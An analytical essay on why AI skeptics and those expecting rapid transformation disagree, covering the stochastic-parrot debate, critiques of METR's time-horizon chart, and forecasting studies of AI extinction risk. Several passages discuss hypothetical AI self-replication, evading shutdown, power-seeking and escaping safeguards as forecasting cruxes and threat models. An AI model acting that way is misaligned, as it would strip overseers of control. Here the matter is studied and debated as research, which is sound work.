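A skeptic can dismiss a result by saying that the system behind it belongs to a category that can't do anything impressive. The best-known category is the "stochastic parrot," a phrase Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for language models that produce fluent text by probability alone. They spent most of the paper asking how big language models should get, and warning about the energy and money that training uses and about the difficulty of knowing what is in a vast collection of internet text. They also acknowledged that bigger models had improved results on a wide range of tests.

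The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio goes through the parrot passage line by line in *🎯🦜* (2026). The passage's central claim is that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent," in a model of the world or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio respects the paper and mostly agrees, since a person writes to tell someone something, while a chatbot writes because someone entered a prompt. He finds the part about the reader hardest to accept, because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, so an imagined reader does shape the text. He also says he is increasingly disoriented by the gap between what the paper claims and what people say it claims.

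The passage is about what lies behind the text and leaves open what the text can accomplish. Salvaggio gives the example of a model that checks live data to see whether a train has left. He grants that this makes the model more useful but thinks it changes little about meaning, since the model is still responding to text. The linguist Emily Bender has argued elsewhere that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn its meaning. Dan Kagan-Kans, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), points out that because of the words "in principle", no improvement in ability could ever count against her argument.

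The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct whether or not Claude understood it, so it doesn't refute Bender's view of meaning. That is acceptable for a philosophical claim, but her view, like Searle's argument about machine intelligence, can't support a forecast of what AI will do.

Kagan-Kans describes how a claim about meaning became a claim about what AI can do. Researchers have cited the 2021 paper around 8,000 times. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1* describing language models as predicting words or rearranging old text, and the novelist Cory Doctorow calling AI a "spicy autocomplete machine." A social media post saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" got more than 70,000 likes. Readers who meet the idea thirdhand believe they have learned what AI can and can't do. The idea also describes current systems poorly, because after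 learning to predict text, they are trained further, with rewards for good answers and step-by-step reasoning.

A critic picked these quotations, so they show that the idea spread but not how many people on the left believe it. Kagan-Kans himself names exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders and several large magazines. A historian commenting on the essay wrote that humanities scholars worry mainly about students who hand their work over to AI, and that the common claim that ChatGPT gets everything wrong is "just cope."

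Bender also proposes replacing the term "AI" with deliberately silly ones such as "mathy maths," so that asking whether it understands anything sounds absurd. Nguyen described private vocabulary like this among the habits of Limbaugh's audience. Kagan-Kans notes that the tactic works less well for other questions, such as whether mathy maths can help people make better decisions, which it almost certainly can. But Bender's objection to "AI" is serious. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term was marketing from the start, when researchers needed a name to tie together the varied projects in a 1950s grant proposal. It still covers protein folding, chess, transcription and chatbots, which makes success in one area look like progress in all of them. That warning is well founded, and anyone who lists AI's achievements should say which kind of system produced each one.

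Some critics no longer claim that the systems don't work. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, object both to people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss AI and to people who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. They ask instead what kind of work the models do and who is worse off because of it. Benchmarks can't answer those questions, so Ray and Guest can reasonably keep their criticism as scores improve. But criticism that doesn't depend on how capable AI is also can't show that AI will fail to transform society.

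### Old and free models

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous." He accused the first group of focusing on what AI does badly while developers extended what it could do. His main example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, who had published lists of simple problems that OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 later solved those problems.

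Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, arguing that Newton confused fixing an example with fixing a type of error. Once a problem is public, it probably ends up in the training data, and a model may then solve it but fail on a slight variation. This concern is legitimate, and a fair way to test it is to write new problems of the same type, keep them private and set the passing score in advance. Without a rule like that, skeptics can always find another failure and companies can claim credit for memorized answers.

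Testing an old model is harder to defend. Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) reports that Marcus asked ChatGPT a series of questions, found mistakes and concluded that belief in AGI was an example of "the madness of crowds." He had used the free version, whose model was about nine months old and was not a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in steps before answering). Most of the recent progress had come from reasoning models.

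The doubling times for software tasks give a rough idea of how much a delay matters. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 40 percent as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every four months, the figure is about 21 percent. Academic research is often delayed longer because peer review is slow. After two years, the newest models would complete tasks about 11 times as long at the slower rate and 64 times as long at the faster one, so a careful study can be out of date when it appears.

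Universities have also lost many of the people who might have challenged the skeptics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, partly because they needed its computing power. This is one observer's impression, but he describes the same kind of sorting that happens when worried employees leave AI companies. Someone who trusts professors and distrusts companies will hear from a larger share of skeptics than there is in the field as a whole.

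Critics can have an innocent reason for judging AI by its free version. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone used reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. A critic who tried the free ChatGPT therefore saw what most people saw, which was good evidence of AI's effect on daily life at the time but not of what AI could do.

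This habit mostly produces a bubble, and trying a newer model is often enough to burst it. The programmer Simon Willison recognized the risk to skeptics early, quoting a warning that people who call AI useless lose all credibility with anyone who has found the tools useful (Willison, 2023).

### Hype as an explanation

If AI is only autocomplete, skeptics have to explain why companies spend so much on it. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call it "a con" in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Doctorow says that technology companies need to convince investors that they will keep growing. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces an interview with Gebru, who co-wrote the parrot paper, by asking whether the story of a superintelligence that will save or destroy humanity is "a massive marketing scheme."

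Kagan-Kans finds it bizarre that the same critics say both that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that the AI can't do the work. Both could be true, because a manager can buy a bad product and still fire people. The hype explanation is weaker for people with nothing to sell. ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users when Newton wrote, and share prices don't explain why those users kept coming back.

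A motive discredits a statement to the extent that the speaker would be as likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a 30 percent chance to a company's claim about an unreleased model, and thinks the chief executive would make the claim with 90 percent probability whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is one, so hearing the claim should neither raise nor lower the reader's estimate. If the model then passes an outside test that it would be four times as likely to pass if the claim were true, the reader should move to about 63 percent. A skeptic who dismisses the test result by bringing up the company's share price ignores evidence that the chief executive's motive does not affect.

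Doubting a company's claim because of its motives is therefore most reasonable when outsiders have only the company's word, as with forecasts, hand-picked demonstrations and models that nobody else can use. Motive is a weak reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked or a product that anyone can try. METR's study of how far AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic falls in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted and mentions that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. METR is a nonprofit with no shares to sell, but readers who can't see the underlying evidence have some reason to reserve judgment.

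The moderate version of the hype argument has held up well. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, told readers to expect both more hype as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares and real advances in their models. The political scientist David Karpf wrote in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real "but the hype is manufactured." The industry's record also justifies some suspicion. Matt Bruenig, a writer on the left who does not share the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology sector had damaged its credibility by spending much of the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. Constant hype also led people to expect a leap in ability from GPT-5, and they were disappointed, although OpenAI's chief executive said the model was mainly meant to be easier to use.

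The argument starts to create an echo chamber when it discredits critics as well as salespeople. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a reply to Newton, says the industry "cultivates its own critics" to obscure the root of the problem. A reader who believes this can dismiss a safety researcher's warning as easily as an executive's boast. Ó hÉigeartaigh says people regularly call him a useful idiot for the big technology companies. In May 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, cut back his posts on Bluesky because AI had become such a fraught subject there. A fairly well-known journalist on the left replied that perhaps people could chase him off the earth too.

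Moderate positions also come under pressure in print. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call it untenable to recognize AI's harms while leaving room for responsible use. They list reactions to expect from people who hold that position, such as defensiveness, righteousness and accusations of hypocrisy. They say that not everyone reacts this way, and they are writing about the ethics of using AI rather than its abilities. Still, a reader of the list could easily mistake a reasonable objection for one of these reactions. Sempere described similar pressure in the opposite direction in the Bay Area.

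Skeptics get the same treatment from their opponents, and those who keep hearing criticism of views they don't hold have some excuse for not listening. Newton's title implied that skeptics believe what they find comforting. Marcus replied that Altman, Musk and others had ridiculed him for years and that their followers sent him hate mail. He also objected that Newton had attributed someone else's opinions to him. Marcus expects AGI to arrive, though not soon, and thinks language models are overrated but already dangerous. He wrote that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about their diminishing returns would be reason to prepare immediately. The educator Benjamin Riley responded to Newton's two camps with a longer list in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which by Willison's (2024) count includes at least nine kinds of skeptic.

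Outside criticism does reach some of these circles. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, writing as a progressive, accepted much of Kagan-Kans's complaint and urged her side to settle on a consistent position.

### The dispute over METR's chart

Many people who expect rapid progress point to one chart, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing.

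METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the times it cannot measure. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the system's time horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A system with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1 would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The chart plots each system's horizon against its release date. Its long-run doubling time, before the recent speedup, was six to seven months.

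Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) makes the most thorough case against the chart. Witkin starts with the tasks, which are tidier than real work. A computer grades them, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and no other people are involved. On the messier half of the tasks, none of the systems in the original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. The systems may also have memorized some solutions, because these were public. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the main collection, and 21 of those 35 had tasks or solutions available online.

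His harshest criticism is of METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most would not win, so many had a reason to work slowly. They also lacked background knowledge, and on a set of problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired outsiders. The chart's error bars leave out the uncertainty in these human times.

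Witkin concluded that the chart could not be fixed. When a commenter on Transformer objected that it must contain some signal, he replied that "the proper update is zero." He added that the chart could inform someone who doubted AI was improving at software engineering at all, but that nobody still doubted this. He claims the chart is too noisy to show how much or how fast AI is improving.

Most of Witkin's criticisms are sound, but this conclusion does not follow from them. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, with long tasks the most exaggerated. But the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If the longest times were 18 times too long, the shortest were correct and the error grew steadily in between, correcting it would stretch a doubling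 time of seven months to about ten. Progress would be slower than the chart suggests but still exponential.

Some of the errors understate the horizons. Thomas Kwa explains in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the human times leave out failed attempts, and that counting these would increase the tasks' measured length. He also concedes several points to the critics. Few of the long tasks have measured human times, so METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. One model's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

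In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but elsewhere the assumption was close to correct. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Readers can correct for this distortion, which they could not do if the chart were pure noise.

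Believers have also criticized the chart. *How to game the METR plot*, on LessWrong, argued that very few tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, which makes it easy for a company to train for them. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the latest estimate of about 12 hours literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She still revised her view of AI's abilities upward. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that some of the chart makes sense and some doesn't, a position that is easier to defend than Witkin's zero.

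Witkin read the study closely, but he drew from it the rule that the right update is zero, and someone who follows that rule will learn nothing from the next point on the chart. His position is more defensible if the question is whether AI will soon transform the economy. Success at self-contained software tasks would be fairly likely whether or not it will, so the chart is much weaker evidence about that than about progress in software.

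METR has since tried to measure some of what the critics said was missing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests in November, and Newsroom America reports that the new tasks were longer and more open-ended. The systems kept improving on work that a computer can check but did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Sayash Kapoor called the broader tests a welcome change and said the weak results did not surprise him.

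### Breakthroughs and the normal-technology view

Even a perfect measure of ability would not settle the dispute for Narayanan and Kapoor. They write in their guide that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more doubtful of their view. This follows from how they think technology changes society, though it may sound like a refusal to consider evidence. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate a new ability from its effects, but they count four stages: building a model, turning it into a product, learning to use it, and adapting organizations and laws. They think benefits and harms come mostly from the later stages, which a better model does not necessarily speed up. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although better technology has existed for decades.

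As a hypothetical example, if the four stages take 5, 2, 5 and 15 years, the whole process takes 27. A breakthrough that cuts the first stage to one year still leaves 23. A transformationalist would reply that very capable AI could also design the products, teach people to use them and take over work without waiting for an organization to change. If it halved the last three stages as well, the total would fall to 12 years. The disagreement is about whether more capable AI would speed up the later stages, and an impressive result on a mathematics test is little evidence either way.

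Narayanan and Kapoor apply their rule to good news as well as bad. When interest in their work surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they told their new admirers that a weak product was no reason to agree with them. Their willingness to turn away this support suggests that they did not invent the rule to dismiss bad news.

Critics still find the position too hard to prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, since it says only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The *AI 2027* forecasters keep asking them to describe 2035 or 2045 and see their refusal as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's view, and that human choices could still lead to very different futures. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.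 Almost no outcome could prove a recommendation about how society should handle AI wrong, so it is important to know which of their statements are forecasts.

The rule about breakthroughs is also slightly too strong. The normal-technology view allows AI to improve quickly, but the superintelligence view requires it, so rapid improvement should be at least somewhat more likely if the superintelligence view is right. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident in the normal-technology view and thinks a major breakthrough has a 40 percent chance of happening this year if that view is correct and a 60 percent chance if superintelligence is coming soon. A breakthrough should lower that confidence to about 61 percent, and a year without one should raise it to about 78 percent. A series of breakthroughs would add up to a larger change. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same problem in reverse, because they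 treat a chatbot's good behavior as almost no evidence about its motives.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is easier to test than this comparison suggests, because it predicts slow adoption, which anyone can observe without waiting for a catastrophe. They have also named some results that would count against them. Adoption has often been slow in the way they describe. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examined why systems that could complete many hour-long tasks had not taken over more of the work people do in under an hour, such as writing email. This was partly because people underused the systems and partly because the systems were less capable than the tests implied. OpenAI now sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models.

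## How often do the two sides meet, and does meeting change minds?

Transformationalists and skeptics seem to work together rarely, although nobody appears to have counted. The best measurements cover a related divide, between researchers who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics. In two long experiments, people who disagreed about the dangers of AI had to explain their views to one another, but in both, most views hardly changed.

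### Separate research communities

AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep very capable systems under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, only 609 matched keywords from both lists, and the rest divided almost evenly between safety and ethics.

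Roytburg and Miller linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. About 83 percent of the links joined people in the same category. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, so it must depend on how they counted people who had worked on both subjects. That group includes 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers, although one stray keyword was enough to put someone in it.

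Roytburg and Miller also worry that the connection between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors sit on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that lead from one field to the other. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the links alone, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Another result is better evidence of separation: 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers were linked through co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The gap is real but modest, and co-authorship is a demanding test, since people can read and learn from colleagues they never write with.

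In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts who knew these fields said the barrier was mainly the difficulty of finding the right people on the other side. They thought both sides wanted much the same thing, and one said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same." There was some resentment that safety groups have more money and are more visible at the conferences meant to unite the fields. People willing to discuss work that crosses the divide may be friendlier to the other side than their colleagues.

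In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at one of the two groups, people who work on AI safety, and examined four places where they form their views: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at a technology company on the community's advice, and reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step, the student gets arguments, friends and job leads from the same people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this account as a warning about monoculture and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it. Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics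 or any other young field.

The divide between safety and ethics researchers differs from the one between transformationalists and skeptics. Some well-known ethics researchers, including Bender and Gebru, are also skeptics. But an ethics researcher who audits hiring software for bias may expect AGI by 2030, and a safety engineer who protects models from attack may not. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers usually complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Someone can believe that and still expect AI to transform society. Economists and historians, who supply many of the skeptics, probably publish little at these twelve conferences. Transformationalists and skeptics could therefore be further apart or closer together than the network suggests.

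### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. One aim, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The tournament had 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them.

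Participants spent four months on four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organizers wanted to reward people for forecasting accurately and for giving explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward was an attempt to change the usual incentives of a debate, in which people gain by winning whether or not the audience ends up better informed.

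*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that large disagreements remained between experts and superforecasters, with "minimal convergence of beliefs." In the institute's follow-up report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other dangers, but the gap was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about the near future, so they mostly disagreed about what would follow from developments that both expected.

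Readers suspected that the participants had not really engaged with each other. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander thought that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Another participant noticed that people sent fewer messages as the tournament went on.

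McCluskey had himself been in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. He admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

To test these complaints, the institute organized an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design and carry out a study together. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study.

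The organizers recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many members of this "concerned" group.

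Participants argued on a private forum, and moderators stepped in when the discussion turned combative. Every two weeks, each skeptic had a video call with a concerned participant, in which both had to summarize the other's view and look for evidence that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere, so they heard more of the case for concern than the other group heard of the case against it.

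The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI that took control but left most people alive would not count. The table shows the median answers to this and several related questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
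|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final answer | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
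| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the groups shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60 percent to 30, said they had done so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their average fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

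Misunderstanding does not explain the result very well. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Skeptics could explain why training a safe AI might be difficult and why competition could make companies careless. Most people in both groups were satisfied with their opponents, although four were not, and some still felt misunderstood. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, complained that the concerned side spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity."

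The table also shows that these skeptics were unusual. Nearly all of them expected AI to surpass people at most valuable mental work by 2100, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI, but they doubted that it would kill everyone by then. Several objected to the label, and one said a 1 percent risk was a high risk. So this experiment, too, is only indirect evidence about people who think AI will transform society slowly or never. The result closest to the dispute about speed is the pair of median years for AI taking over from humans, which are four centuries apart.

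The organizers recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent does not measure how divided forecasters or AI researchers are in general. The recruiting may also have favored people who were hard to persuade. The skeptics had already been through a four-month tournament that covered AI, and anyone whose estimate had ended up above 1 percent would not have qualified. This is the argument filter in reverse, because it excluded people whom the arguments had moved. On the concerned side, most had probably heard the main objections years earlier. Kestin and Soares found that a single evening shifted the views of a Harvard audience more, but the people who moved most were newer to the subject.

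The groups were also very small, and the median of 11 people is one person's answer. There was no comparison group that read the news for eight weeks without debating anyone. But the organizers picked articulate, cooperative people, paid them by the hour and gave them moderators. If views barely moved under those conditions, an exchange on social media is unlikely to move equally committed people any further.

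### Evidence that would change their minds

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The best became 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four that they studied for about an hour. Almost all of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

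To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "value of information," which is how much a person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. A question scores well if the answer would change the person's mind a lot and if they are unsure what the answer will be. The measure starts with a number for how uncertain someone is. If *p* is the probability they give to a catastrophe, their uncertainty is

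−*p* × log(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

using logarithms to base 10. It is zero when they are certain either way and greatest at 50 percent. The value of information is the amount by which they expect this number to fall.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent. Her estimates have to average out to 20 percent, so if it doesn't happen, the figure must fall to 15.7 percent. The calculation has three steps:

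- Her uncertainty now, at 20 percent, is 0.2173.
- It would be 0.2575 at 28 percent and 0.1887 at 15.7 percent. Weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, the average is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128.
- The value of information is the difference, 0.0045.

An oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173 of her uncertainty. The answer to the shutdown question would remove about 2 percent of that on average, which would still have ranked it among the concerned group's better questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data files include a simpler case. A skeptic called Eve put the risk at 3 percent and said it would still be 3 percent if AI were behind major cyberattacks that hurt people, so learning whether such attacks had happened would not change her estimate.

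The answers to six questions would not have changed the median person's view in either group, including some questions that often come up in public debate. One was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030, and another was whether AI would write successful apps and publishable review articles by itself. In some cases the wording may have been at fault. For example, both sides cared whether AI systems would seek power, but published examples of this would not have changed the median person's view in either group. A few participants explained that such examples would be easy to produce, or that the answer would depend too much on who was judging.

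The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics wanted to know whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more. Concerned participants wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's would stay the same.

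This could be a sign of an echo chamber, but Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that when someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen something new. The trust was also somewhat lopsided. Concerned participants would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, though less than if alignment researchers did.

The question whose answer was expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, and this was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs.

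Learning whether METR had found these abilities would do little to settle the disagreement between one typical pair. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent and the gap would narrow to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gave a 22 percent chance that METR would find them, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, which Rosenberg and colleagues put at roughly 5 percent of the disagreement.

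The expected agreement would come mostly from concerned participants slowly becoming less worried over years in which nothing alarming happened. An alarming result would raise the median skeptic's estimate sharply, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but skeptics gave such a result only a 1 percent chance. A few concerned participants said it would reassure them, because it would show that testing had caught the problem in time, so the same result could push some pairs further apart.

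Arithmetic partly explains the small numbers. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent cannot coherently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it above 1 percent, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their present one. The participants also considered each question separately. Nobody asked them about combinations of surprises, which might move them much further.

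### Disagreement among podcast guests

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) suggests which parts of the argument people disagree about. It uses transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews many researchers and executives who work on AI. Most of these guests never debated each other, but the study shows how their arguments conflict.

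Two language models independently broke each guest's statements into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined their work. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but didn't state. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

The podcast yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82 percent of the pairs. The researchers then used the models to look for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the others were resolved. The table compares how often each kind of premise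 appeared in the arguments with how often it was at the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
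| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will behave. LeCun expects it to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will be able to counter bad ones, as spam filters do. Yampolskiy thinks systems that can rewrite themselves will eventually escape any safeguard, and that there would be no second chance. Better moral arguments would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the technology.

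Values seemed to matter more on a third topic, friendship and romance with AI, because speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could count as real. But there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so that difference could be due to chance.

Values still accounted for about a ninth of the root disagreements about existential risk, and the true share may be higher. Guests left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated. The models could supply a missing premise if an argument needed it to make sense, but not a commitment that shaped someone's views without appearing in the argument. Most of the conversations were about science and technology, which also makes disputes over mechanisms more likely. The reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Someone who distrusts technology companies could easily find the technical arguments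 against them more convincing.

Even so, the adversarial collaboration led to much the same conclusion by a very different method. Its participants had eight weeks in which unstated values could have emerged, but they still disagreed mainly about what AI would do and how people would respond.

### Why views barely moved

One explanation is that the two groups started too far apart. The skeptics in the collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that people are hard to wipe out. The concerned group started from the precedent that the arrival of humans drove many large animals to extinction. Neither precedent is obviously the right one, and the choice matters a lot. Going from a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe to 25 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333, equivalent to more than eight independent pieces of evidence that are each twice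 as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Even the METR result that skeptics would find alarming has a ratio of only about 10 for the median skeptic, so two reasonable people could update correctly on everything they heard in eight weeks and remain almost as far apart as before.

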